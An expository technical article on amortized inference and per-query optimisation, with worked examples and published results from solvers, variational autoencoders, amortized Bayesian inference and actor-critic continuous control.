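# Amortized inference and per-query optimisation in learned decision-making

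## Two ways to compute a decision

Amortized inference trains a model, usually a neural network, on many instances of a problem so that it can predict the answer to a new instance in a single pass. The name comes from statistics, where researchers first used it for a step in fitting probabilistic models. It refers to spreading the heavy computation, done once during training, over all later queries. The same technique appears under other names in robotics, game-playing programs, power-grid scheduling and aircraft collision avoidance. The alternative, per-query optimisation, runs a solver or search procedure from scratch on each new instance. A trained network often answers hundreds or thousands of times faster than a solver, but it makes errors that a solver would not make, and the proofs that come with many solvers do not apply to it.

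Both approaches address one mathematical problem, which Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes as

y*(x) = argmin f(y; x), with the minimum taken over y.

The context x is the input that defines one instance, and y is a candidate answer. The objective f scores each answer in that context, lower being better, and y*(x) is the answer with the lowest score. For a walking robot, x holds the angles and velocities of the joints, y holds the torques for the motors, and f scores those torques in that state. Many problems also have constraints, such as the maximum load on a power line, and an answer that satisfies all of them is called feasible.

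An iterative solver starts from an initial y, evaluates f or its gradient, improves y and repeats until a stopping test succeeds. It starts again for the next x, although neighbouring contexts tend to have similar solutions. Amortized optimisation exploits that similarity. The designer chooses a distribution p(x) over contexts, draws many samples from it and trains a network until its output ŷ(x) scores well on average. After training, the network maps x directly to ŷ(x). According to Amos, this works best when the solution is predictable from x, has no more than several thousand dimensions, and the contexts come from a narrow class of problems.

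### A worked example

Let f(y; x) = (y − x²)², with x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. A solver minimises f by returning y = x², where f is zero. The value of f at any other answer is therefore its optimality gap, the difference in objective between that answer and the optimum. Suppose the network is an affine function a + bx. Because x² is symmetric about zero, the best slope is zero and the best constant is the average of x², so the trained network outputs 1/3 for every x.

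| Context x | Solver's answer | Network's answer | Gap | Gap after one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 2 (outside the training range) | 4 | 1/3 | 13.4 | 3.36 |
| Average over −1 to 1 | | | 0.089 | 0.022 |

The mean gap is 4/45, or 0.089. The worst gap in the range is 4/9, or 0.444, which is five times the mean. It can be this large because training minimised the average gap without limiting the gap in any single context. At x = 2 the gap is about 150 times the mean. A network that could also output a multiple of x² would remove all these gaps. A large general-purpose network could also fit x² closely between −1 and 1, but training would not determine its output at x = 2.

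The amortization gap is how far the network's answer falls short of the best answer of the same form for that one context. In this example the answer can be any number, so the amortization gap equals the optimality gap. The two gaps differ in variational autoencoders, a class of image models.

### Refining a prediction

Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never evaluates f once training is over, and semi-amortized if it does. The affine network is fully amortized. A semi-amortized version adds a gradient step at query time. The gradient of f is 2(y − x²), so a step of size 1/4 moves y to the midpoint between itself and the solution:

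y − ¼ · 2(y − x²) = ½(y + x²).

The distance to the solution halves, and the gap, which is the square of that distance, falls to a quarter. This happens at every x, including x = 2, because the step uses the objective of the present context and owes nothing to the training distribution. Seven steps bring the gap at x = 2 below 0.001. (A step of size 1/2 would land on the solution at once. The smaller step stands in for harder problems, where no step size does that.)

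The network can be trained separately from the optimisation steps or together with them. With a warm start, the network learns only to predict the solution, and a solver starts from that prediction. End-to-end training scores the answer after the K steps, so the network can learn a starting point from which those steps make fast progress, even if another point lies closer to the solution. In *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms*, Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2023) trained networks this way for algorithms that repeat one update until the result stops changing, and significantly reduced the number of iterations on problems from control, statistics and signal processing. This training is harder because differentiating through the steps requires second derivatives of f and memory for every intermediate answer, and the gradients can explode. Amos notes that most such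 methods therefore train through only tens of steps, while solving a problem from scratch may take 100,000 steps or over a million.

A good starting point saves less time when the solver converges quickly without it. In the worked example, the mean gap is 1/5 from the uninformed start y = 0 and 4/45 from the network's output, which is 2.25 times smaller. A single gradient step makes the gap four times smaller, so training the network saves only about 0.6 of a step.

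Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the algorithm stores M solved instances in advance. At query time it retrieves the solution of the nearest stored instance and takes K gradient steps from it, and the result must be accurate to within ε in every context, not just on average. In the worked example, where the stored points are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the worst gap is at most 4/(M² · 4ᴷ). Reaching a gap of 0.0001 takes about 200 stored solutions with no steps and about 25 with three steps. Each step halves the number of stored solutions needed. For a ten-dimensional context, the corresponding factor in the paper's bounds is 2¹⁰, about a thousand. By the same arithmetic, replacing steps with memory takes a lot of memory. If a solver already shrinks its error by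 a constant factor at each step, even a modest speed-up over it needs memory that grows exponentially with K. The proofs cover convex problems and nearest-neighbour retrieval. A network that interpolates well between examples may need fewer of them, so the counts do not transfer directly to neural networks.

Measured speed-ups follow the same pattern. Amos, Luise and colleagues (2023), in *Meta Optimal Transport*, trained networks to predict the cheapest way of moving goods from supply points to demand points on a globe. The raw prediction was about 37,500 times faster than running Sinkhorn, the standard iterative algorithm, to optimality. When they used the prediction as a warm start and required Sinkhorn to reach a fixed error, the speed-up was a factor of 11, from 0.88 to 0.078 seconds. On images of handwritten digits, it was a factor of two. A headline speed-up for a fully amortized network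 therefore comes from comparing answers of different quality, unless the comparison fixes the accuracy. The speed-up also depends on the baseline solver. The tutorial's figures, from 700 to 25,000 times, come from comparisons with Adam, a general-purpose gradient method, and some would have been smaller against a specialised solver.

On some problems a single pass is not enough. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) compares a fully amortized, one-shot network with two learned iterative methods, and the one-shot network does substantially worse than both.

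### Two ways to train the network

Regression on solved examples minimises the average squared distance between the network's output ŷ(x) and the solver's answer y*(x). Objective-based training minimises the average of f(ŷ(x); x) by following the gradient of f, so it needs no solved examples. In the worked example the two losses are identical because f is the squared distance to the solution.

Regression and objective-based training can give different results. If f = (y² − x²)², then x and −x are equally good answers. If the solver returns each of them half the time, regression drives a network of any size towards their average, zero, which is the worst point between the two solutions. Objective-based training gives both answers zero loss and can settle on either. Regression also has a weakness when the objective is steep in one direction and flat in another. If f = y₁² + 100y₂², an error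 of 0.1 raises f by 0.01 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, but the regression loss counts both errors the same.

Objective-based training has the problems of gradient descent instead. The gradient of (y² − x²)² is zero at y = 0, so a network whose outputs start near zero learns slowly at first. On a bumpier objective, it can end in a poor local minimum. Objective-based training also needs an f that is quick to evaluate and differentiate. Regression has the advantage when f is slow to compute or when many good solutions are already available.

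The weaknesses of both losses are clearer on constrained problems. *Cheap Thrills* (Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a synthetic nonconvex problem with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. The solver's answers had a mean objective of −2.40, where lower is better, and practically no violations. A network trained by regression on high-quality solver answers had a mean objective of −6.16, which is not an improvement because its answers broke the constraints: its violations summed to 10.7 on the equalities and 71.6 on the inequalities for an average instance, and to 199 on the inequalities for the worst one. Training on the objective plus a penalty for violations cut the average sums to 0.96 and 0.03, but the mean objective rose to −0.06. Increasing the penalty to enforce the constraints more strictly makes the loss so steep and irregular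 that training stalls.

Nguyen and colleagues got the best results by combining the losses. They ran the solver for half a second on each of 800 instances, which was too short for it to converge on any of them. They trained the network briefly on these poor answers, then switched to objective-based training. For FSNet, a method that repairs the network's predictions iteratively until they nearly satisfy the constraints, the mean objective improved from −0.73 to −3.28, with average violations below 0.0001. The solver, IPOPT, reached only −2.40. IPOPT searches locally, so the most likely explanation is that it stopped in worse local minima than the ones the network learned to predict.

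### When training pays for itself

Let T be the time for preparation (solving examples and training), s the solver's time per query and n the network's. The network has recovered its cost after

N = T/(s − n)

queries. With 100 hours of preparation, a solver that takes one second and a network that takes one millisecond, N is about 360,000. A controller that makes one decision per second reaches that number in a little over four days. If n is not smaller than s, the network never recovers its cost.

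In measurements by Nguyen and colleagues, the solver took 4.02 seconds per instance and the network trained by regression took about 0.0005 seconds. Preparation took 28,308 seconds, so the break-even count N is about 7,050. Solving 7,000 training examples took 28,118 of those seconds. In general, solving M examples with the same solver takes M times s, so the break-even count always exceeds M. This minimum does not apply to objective-based training, which needs no solved examples. FSNet, which was trained this way, needed 990 seconds of preparation and 0.04 seconds per query, so it breaks even at about 250 queries. Its answers nearly satisfied the constraints, while those of the regression network did not. For most of the problems in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025), however, training the learned optimiser takes longer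 than solving the examples.

Published break-even counts vary widely. *EnerGNN* (2026) reports that a method combining a network with an exact solver took 18.1 hours to prepare and broke even after about 125 instances of a hard knapsack problem, which implies a saving of almost nine minutes per instance. On an auction problem it never broke even, because the commercial solver Gurobi was already faster. In *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025), training takes 3.4 hours and saves 27 milliseconds per batch of inputs, so breaking even takes about 453,000 batches. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) reports that learned warm starts for finding the most probable state of a probabilistic model broke even in only five of 30 combinations of model and method, in one case after 15,278 queries. The other 25 combinations saved no time per query.

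The break-even point depends only on total computing time. If a robot must act within ten milliseconds, it can't use a solver that takes one second, however few queries there are. The designer has to compare the network with whatever the solver can produce in ten milliseconds.

### What a solver guarantees

The main argument for spending s on every query is the guarantee that comes with the answer. A full guarantee means that the answer is feasible up to a small tolerance, its objective is within a known distance of the optimum, and the user can confirm both with a stopping test that doesn't require knowing the optimum. In the worked example, the test can use the gradient g = 2(y − x²), because the gap between the objective and the optimum equals g²/4. Stopping once g is between −0.02 and 0.02 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.0001. More generally, if f curves upwards everywhere at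 a rate of at least μ, the gap is at most g²/(2μ). For constrained convex problems, such as simplified models of power-grid dispatch, the bound comes from a companion problem called the dual.

All this depends on conditions that can fail, such as the model being correct. If the right target in the worked example were x² + 0.5, the solver would certify a gap of zero while the true gap was 0.25 in every context. The risk is greater when f is a learned network, since a thorough optimiser may find answers that score well only because of the network's errors.

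The problem must also be tractable. On a nonconvex problem, a local solver usually guarantees only that no nearby answer is better, and the FSNet result suggests how much better the answers it misses can be. Amortization is not a general remedy for intractability. Amos observes that in most of amortization's successes, classical methods could already solve a single instance reasonably well, and the burden was having to solve repeatedly.

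Finally, the solver needs enough time. Nguyen and colleagues capped IPOPT's running time on their synthetic problem. It converged on none of the instances with a cap of 0.5 seconds, on 56 per cent with 4 seconds, and on all of them with 10. With the 0.5-second cap, its answers violated the inequality constraints by 122 in total, more than the regression network did on average. A solver that runs out of time is no more trustworthy than a network, unless its algorithm keeps intermediate answers feasible.

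### Checking an answer and verifying a rule

The bound g²/4 does not depend on how y was computed, so a system can also use it to check a network's answer. It computes ŷ(x), evaluates the gradient there and accepts the answer if the bound is small enough. Amos recommends falling back on a standard solver when a prediction is poor, as do Amos and colleagues for transport problems. This protects quality but reduces the speed-up. Suppose a gap of up to 0.1 is acceptable in the worked example. The constant answer 1/3 then passes for about two thirds of the contexts between −1 and 1, and the rest go to the solver. If the solver takes one second and the network one millisecond, the average query takes about a third of a second, so the speed-up falls from a thousandfold to about threefold. The slowest query takes slightly longer than the solver alone, so the fallback does not help a system with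 a hard deadline.

Such checks are only as good as the available test. Substituting the answer into the constraints is usually a quick way to check feasibility. Bounding the optimality gap is also quick for many convex problems, but for other problems it is often as hard as solving the original problem.

Checking tests one answer after the network has produced it. Verifying the rule means proving a property for every context in a region before anyone uses the network. An award abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, makes the same distinction for ordinary software, where a checker tests the output for a specific input and formal verification establishes correctness on all inputs before execution. For the affine network, the proof takes one line. Between −1 and 1, x² lies between 0 and 1, so it differs from 1/3 by at most 2/3, and the gap never exceeds 4/9. This proof covers infinitely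 many contexts, which testing could not do, but it does not cover x = 2. For a network with thousands of units, the proof requires specialised software and can take a great deal of computation. A solver's convergence theorem also covers a whole rule, but it follows from a few properties of f, such as its curvature, so mathematicians can prove it once for every problem with those properties.

Statistical guarantees lie in between. Sambharya and colleagues derive PAC-Bayes bounds for their learned warm starts. With high probability over the choice of training samples, these bounds keep the average error on new contexts from the same distribution, p(x), below a computed number. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) applies such bounds to a family of quadratic problems in 20 variables, where the guaranteed performance of the learned warm start beats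 both an uninformed start and a start from the nearest solved example. The bounds do not guarantee that any particular answer is accurate, and they no longer apply if the contexts come from a different distribution.

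## Variational autoencoders: measuring the amortization gap

A variational autoencoder is a statistical model of data such as images, with two neural networks. The decoder takes a short vector z of hidden (latent) variables and assigns a probability to every possible image x. To generate an image, the model draws z from a standard Gaussian distribution, the prior, and passes it through the decoder. Training requires the reverse step of inferring which values of z could have produced a given image. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, the posterior p(z|x), but computing it means integrating over all values of z, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The model therefore uses an approximation q(z), usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each latent variable. The second network, the encoder, predicts those means and variances from the image in one pass.

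The context here is the image, and the answer is the list of means and variances. The objective is the evidence lower bound, for which higher is better:

L[q] = the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z), with z drawn from q.

A solver could maximise L separately for each image. The encoder amortizes that work.

### Splitting the error

Since p(x, z) = p(x) p(z|x), the bound L[q] equals log p(x) minus the average of log q(z) − log p(z|x). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So L[q] never exceeds log p(x), and the shortfall measures how far q is from the posterior.

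Let q be the encoder's answer and q* the best distribution of the same form for that one image. Adding and subtracting L[q*] gives

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from restricting q to a simple form and would remain even with a perfect solver. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the extra loss from using the encoder's prediction. Both are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a gap of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

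Suppose the exact posterior over two latent variables is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An approximation that treats the variables as independent cannot represent the correlation, so even the best one gives a lower bound 0.51 nats below log p(x). If the encoder predicts the variances of that best approximation but misplaces one mean by 0.6, the bound drops by another 0.50 nats. Optimising the approximation for this image would recover only the 0.50 nats.

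### How large the gaps were

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10 colour photographs reduced to one bit per colour channel. To estimate q* for each image, they set q to the prior and then adjusted its parameters with Adam, stopping when the average bound over 100 steps had failed to improve ten times in a row. Because this took so much computation, they did it for only 1,000 images from each of the first two datasets and 100 from CIFAR. To estimate log p(x), they ran two sampling methods that both give lower bounds and took the higher value. In a check on simulated data, the better method was accurate to within 0.1 nats for the first two datasets and within 1 nat for CIFAR.

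They trained one set of models with a Gaussian q and another with a more flexible q, made by reshaping a Gaussian with learned transformations. The table gives average gaps in nats on training images. The last column comes from models whose encoders had 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200.

| Dataset and form of q | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
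| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST, flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR, Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |
| CIFAR, flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | – |

With a Gaussian q, amortization accounts for 48 per cent of the total gap on MNIST and 72 per cent on CIFAR. These figures may understate its share, because if Adam fails to reach the true q*, part of the amortization gap is counted as approximation gap. The flexible q nearly removed the approximation gap on CIFAR, but most of the error remained.

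The Gaussian does surprisingly well partly because training pushes the decoder towards posteriors that a Gaussian fits. The best Gaussian scores 23 nats below the best flexible distribution in the MNIST model trained with a flexible q, but only 0.4 nats below it in the model trained with a Gaussian q. The objective therefore changes to suit the approximation, whereas an ordinary solver's objective is fixed.

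These averages also hide variation between images. Cremer and colleagues plotted posteriors from a small model with two latent variables, and for one image the encoder's Gaussian barely overlapped the true posterior.

### Capacity, training and new data

An encoder can fall short of q* because it lacks the capacity to reproduce q* for every image, because training failed to find good weights, or because it generalises poorly from the training images to new ones.

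The larger encoders show the effect of capacity, which Cremer and colleagues tested more severely by training encoders with no hidden layers on a fixed MNIST decoder. The amortization gap was 43.2 nats with a Gaussian q and about 13 with either of two more flexible forms, whose transformation parameters had partly compensated for the encoder's limited capacity. Improvements credited to a more flexible approximate posterior may therefore come largely from a smaller amortization gap.

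For some models, no function maps each observation to its optimal q, so even an arbitrarily large encoder cannot close the gap. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when such a function exists. It exists if the model draws each latent variable independently of the other latent variables and observations, and if each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on parameters shared by the whole dataset. Two identical observations then have the same optimal q. The variational autoencoder meets these conditions, so a sufficiently expressive encoder could in principle close the gap on the training images.

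Their simplest example is x = θ + τz + noise, where θ is an unknown shared constant and the noise has variance σ². The optimal mean of z for an observation x is

τ(x − x̄)/(σ² + τ²),

where x̄ is the average of all the observations, and the optimal variance is the same for every observation. A slope, an intercept and a variance are enough, however large the dataset. With 10,000 observations, the amortized method reached the same optimum as separate optimisation in about a tenth of the iterations.

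In a hidden Markov model, each latent variable depends on the previous one, as successive speech sounds do, so the optimal q for an observation can depend on the observations around it. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models, no function of a fixed part of the data gives the optimal q for every latent variable. A wider input sometimes solves the problem. In another time-series model, where each latent variable depends on the previous observation, a network with four units per layer closed the gap when it received both the current and the previous observation, while a network with 20 units per layer failed to close it with the current observation alone.

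Their experiments also show the effect of imperfect training separately from that of limited capacity. On a nonlinear model, networks large enough to match separate optimisation still failed to converge within 20,000 iterations from some random starting points. Margossian and Blei suggest checking for a gap after training by running a few optimisation steps on each observation separately. If the objective improves, a gap remains, though the cause could be either limited capacity or imperfect training.

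That check covers only the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, Cremer and colleagues found roughly the same approximation gap on training and held-out images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A model with a larger encoder and one with a flexible q assigned similar probabilities to held-out images, but the bound L[q] was significantly lower for the model with the larger encoder. The encoder's extra capacity had helped on the training images, but the benefit did not carry over to held-out ones. Optimising q for each new image avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the encoder.

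### Speed and refinement

The encoder is much faster than optimising each image separately. On a batch of 1,024 MNIST images, Amos found that a pre-trained encoder took 0.4 milliseconds, while 2,000 steps of Adam took 8 seconds. Amos puts the speed-up at about 25,000 times (the rounded times give 20,000). Adam started from zero for every image, so a better starting point would reduce the ratio.

The comparison also leaves out the time needed to train the encoder. The usual break-even calculation is awkward here because the encoder and decoder train together, and every training step already needs a q for each image in the batch. Over a million training steps, finding q by optimisation would take 93 days at 8 seconds per batch, while predicting it with the encoder would take less than seven minutes at 0.4 milliseconds per batch.

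A semi-amortized method keeps some of this speed and refines the prediction. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) used the encoder to predict a starting point, took 10 or 20 gradient steps on L for the individual example, and then updated both networks using the score after the last step. They limited the size of the gradients during this end-to-end training. Without that limit, the model came to rely on the refinement, and the encoder's starting points became poor.

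The first test of the method used artificial sequences from a known decoder, so only the quality of inference could differ. The true average of −log p(x) was about 19.63 nats. The upper bound on it was 21.77 with an ordinary encoder, 22.33 with 20 optimisation steps from a random start, and 20.13 with the semi-amortized method. Combining the encoder's prediction with optimisation steps therefore removed about three quarters of the gap between the ordinary encoder's bound and the true value.

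On questions and answers from Yahoo, the gap had also damaged the decoder. Kim and colleagues scored models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. An ordinary language model without latent variables scored 61.6. The variational autoencoder scored 62.5 and made almost no use of its latent variables, while the semi-amortized version used them and scored 60.4. Optimising q for 40 steps at test time improved the ordinary variational autoencoder's perplexity only from 62.7 to 62.3, because its decoder had already learned from poor values of q. The semi-amortized method is slower to train, since every update runs through the decoder several times.

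### When a weaker encoder gives a better model

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, found that a more powerful encoder can make the model worse, although it might be expected to help if poor inference damages the decoder. On MNIST, a larger encoder lowered the log-probability of test images by 0.5 to 0.8 nats compared with the standard encoder, while restricting the encoder raised it. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces the encoder to give similar answers for similar images. On MNIST, this raised the test log-probability by about 0.5 nats and cut the combined approximation and amortization gap from 8.54 to 6.34. On OMNIGLOT, a dataset of handwritten characters, the log-probability rose by 1.0 while the gap grew slightly.

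This happens because the training objective is log p(x) minus the total gap, so the decoder incurs a penalty for any posterior that the encoder cannot predict. A smooth encoder increases the penalty for complicated decoders, which limits overfitting. Shu and colleagues chose datasets with relatively little training data, where overfitting is a serious risk, and too much smoothing made the models worse again. Kim and colleagues' text model had a different problem, since its decoder was not using the latent variables. A smaller amortization gap on the training data therefore does not reliably indicate a better model.

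### Amortized Bayesian inference since 2025

Current work also applies amortization beyond autoencoders. In amortized Bayesian inference, a researcher simulates many datasets from a statistical model and trains a network to map a dataset to a posterior. The statistical model stays fixed, so each dataset has one correct posterior, which a slower method can sometimes compute for comparison.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, made this comparison for networks that read a whole table of labelled examples and predict a new row's label in one pass. They trained a network on synthetic tables labelled by small random neural networks, then compared its predictions with a reference from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method, run with 24 chains per task. The amortized predictions came close to the reference.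 The remaining error depended on how common a table size was in training. It appeared at small sizes when the training sizes were spread uniformly, and at large sizes when training favoured small tables.

Hülskamp and colleagues divide the network's average error into parts due to limited capacity, the optimiser and the finite number of training datasets. Synthetic data are practically unlimited, so the last part should vanish. But separately trained networks still disagreed with more data and larger models, which suggests that the optimiser is responsible, possibly along with limited capacity. Averaging the predictions of several networks consistently improved them, but it removes only the error on which the networks differ, not the error they share. It also uses the same fixed networks for every query rather than optimising for each dataset.

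Real data may resemble none of the simulations, a problem known as misspecification. MCMC would still target the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, a network's answer can depart from that posterior and reflect the training distribution instead. The reported uncertainty may then not correspond to Bayesian reasoning under any coherent model.

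Some remedies change the training. Bayes' rule implies that p(θ) p(x|θ)/p(θ|x) has the same value for all parameters θ, so training can penalise a network whose posterior breaks this rule on real data, even when the right answer is unknown. Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tested this on two synthetic and two real problems of choosing between models. The penalty made the results more robust, even under severe misspecification, provided that the likelihood p(x|θ) was available. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) instead learns a model of the discrepancy between simulations and unlabelled real observations. Training takes more computation, but inference remains a fast network prediction. The correction can only represent the kinds of discrepancy the researcher allowed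 for, such as Gaussian errors.

*BayesFlow 2* also supports correction for each query. The user tests which new datasets resemble the simulations and spends extra computation only on the rest. If the likelihood is available, importance sampling can adjust the answer. It draws parameter values from the network's posterior q(θ|x) and weights each by p(θ) p(x|θ)/q(θ|x), so that values the network draws too rarely count for more. A smoothing step keeps a few enormous weights from dominating the result. Reweighting moves the answer towards the posterior of the assumed model, so it can correct the network's error but not a mistake in the model. If the network's draws miss a region of the posterior, reweighting cannot restore it, and the dataset needs a slower method such as MCMC.

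## Continuous control: a policy network against optimising a learned value function

In continuous control, an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torques for a robot's joints, and a controller must choose a new action many times a second. Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can write down how good an action is. The system receives a numerical reward after each action and is trained to collect the most reward over time.

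Actor-critic methods train two networks for this. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The actor, or policy network, maps the state to an action. The critic learns from the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. Training adjusts the critic until the two sides roughly agree over a store of recorded experience.

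Given a critic Q, choosing an action in state s means finding the a that maximises Q(s, a). Amos treats the policy network as an amortized solver for this problem. The network takes the state as context and outputs an action, and training adjusts its weights to raise the average Q-value of its actions over the recorded states. The alternative is to run an optimiser on the critic in every state. Neither approach looks several steps ahead, as a planner would, because Q(s, a) already estimates future reward.

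### Speed on a simulated humanoid

Amos timed both approaches on a simulated humanoid with 45 state variables and 17 joint torques. For 1,000 states from an expert's run, the policy network produced all the actions in 0.65 milliseconds. Using Adam to maximise the learned value function, starting from an action of zero in each state, took about 1,000 times as long, or roughly 0.65 seconds.

As with the encoder timing, the ratio leaves out training time and depends on Adam starting from an uninformed guess. The comparison also processes the 1,000 states together on a graphics card, so it does not measure the delay for a robot that handles one state at a time.

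The comparison's most important omission is that it does not measure how well the humanoid moves. It scores each action by the critic alone, on a scale that stops at the value of the expert's action, so it would not show an implausibly high score. The critic is a neural network with errors, and maximising it directly would very likely produce actions that score well on Q but work badly on the real system. Amos acknowledges that the comparison ignores this issue.

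### Replacing the policy network with a learned optimiser

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, measured how far a policy network falls short of the best answer and tried to close the gap. Their baseline was soft actor-critic, a widely used method whose policy network outputs a distribution over actions, given by a mean and a standard deviation for each action dimension. The objective in state s, for which higher is better, is

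J = the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s), with a drawn from π.

The second term favours distributions that spread over many actions, and α sets its weight. Dividing J by α gives the variational autoencoder's evidence lower bound with Q/α in place of log p(x, z), so the policy network plays the same role as the encoder. Its amortization gap for a given state is the difference in J between the best Gaussian and the one the network predicts.

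Marino and colleagues replaced the direct mapping with a network that refines its output in steps. At each step, the network takes the state, the current mean and standard deviation, and the gradient of J, and outputs an improved mean and standard deviation. They usually ran five steps per decision. The learned optimiser was about ten times more efficient than Adam or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples actions and refits its distribution to the best ones.

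To estimate the gap, they took each policy's output in 100 random states, ran further gradient ascent on J and recorded the improvement. The learned optimiser had a smaller average gap than the direct network in all four environments. However, each method trained its own critic, so the two gaps are measured against different objectives, and either critic may be biased.

The learned optimiser also earned at least as much reward as soft actor-critic on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The smaller gap in the finished policy explains almost none of this, because Marino and colleagues found that the gaps were small relative to J and had a negligible effect on reward at evaluation. Better optimisation helped during training by leading the system to explore where the critic's estimates were highest. On HalfCheetah, a running task, training with more updates per decision generally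 gave higher rewards.

Some of the benefit came from variety rather than accuracy. When two different actions are both good, a direct network with a Gaussian output can only converge on one, while the learned optimiser can reach either from a random starting point. To separate the two effects, Marino and colleagues gave the direct network a more flexible distribution that can cover several good actions. This recovered part of the shortfall on Hopper and Walker2d, but the direct network still performed poorly on HalfCheetah.

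The learned optimiser can also handle a change of objective, because it uses the gradient of J at query time. On HalfCheetah, Marino and colleagues switched it from an ordinary critic to value estimates computed with a learned dynamics model, and it immediately matched the performance of a system trained on those estimates. A direct network would need retraining. The optimiser's computing time grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the gains from further updates shrink quickly, and even one update can work well.

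### When the objective is wrong

An optimiser that maximises a learned critic favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose action A is common in the recorded data and action B is rare, and two critics trained separately give the estimates below.

| Action | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Mean | Mean − 1 s.d. | Mean − 2.5 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
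| B | 4 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

A policy network that outputs A has a gap of 2 on the mean estimate. An exact optimiser chooses B, which closes the gap but lowers the true value from 10 to 4, so the network's failure to optimise fully is an advantage in this state.

The error then spreads through the Bellman equation. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to this state should receive a training target of r + 4.0 if the policy then chooses B. It receives r + 11.9 instead, so the critic overestimates the earlier action too. A system that keeps acting in its environment will eventually try B and record the poor result. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, so it can't correct the error this way.

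A common safeguard is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, which equals the mean minus β standard deviations with β = 1. In the table, that still leaves B slightly ahead of A. Marino and colleagues found that β = 1 was too weak for their learned optimiser, which produced more overestimation than the direct network and a policy that changed faster during training. Raising β to 2.5 in the critics' training targets reduced both problems. In the table, β = 2.5 puts B well below A. A very large β makes the estimates too pessimistic and harms training. The penalty also works only when the critics disagree. If both had valued B at 12, no β would have lowered that estimate.

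Best-of-N selection, also used for text generation with language models, is a simpler form of per-query optimisation. It draws N candidate actions from a policy and executes the one with the highest Q. Drawing candidates from the policy limits how unusual the chosen action can be, but selection still favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. If all the candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4 appears, on average, 1.03 better than a typical candidate and the best of 16 appears 1.77 better, although neither is a true improvement.

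### Guiding a flow policy at query time

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, did all the optimisation at query time. They used a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps by predicting a velocity at each step. They trained it only to imitate the actions in a fixed dataset, and trained the critic separately, also using only recorded actions.

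Their method, Q-Guided Flow, steers each step with the critic's gradient. The critic has learned the values of finished actions, so its gradient at a half-finished, noisy one is unreliable. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the method therefore extrapolates from the current point aₜ along the velocity v to an estimate of the finished action:

â = aₜ + (1 − t)v.

It computes the gradient of Q at â, multiplies it by a guidance weight and adds the result to v before taking the next step. A larger weight emphasises value more and imitation less.

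Zhou and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks, using four robot-arm environments with five tasks each. The datasets held 100 million recorded transitions, and every method used the same critic. The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten training runs, and the last column averages the four environments.

| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | Button puzzle | Household scene | Average |
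|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Guided Flow | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| Best method that trains the policy on Q (EDP) | 74.3 | 13.8 | 38.2 | 78.1 | 51.1 |
| Guidance from the gradient at the noisy action (QFQL) | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Gradient steps on the finished action | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |

Guidance at query time therefore did about as well as the best method that trained the policy to maximise Q. Applying gradient steps to a finished action, the usual way to refine a network's prediction, did far worse than guiding the steps that produce the action. For each environment, the researchers tuned each method on two of the five tasks, and the scores include those two tasks.

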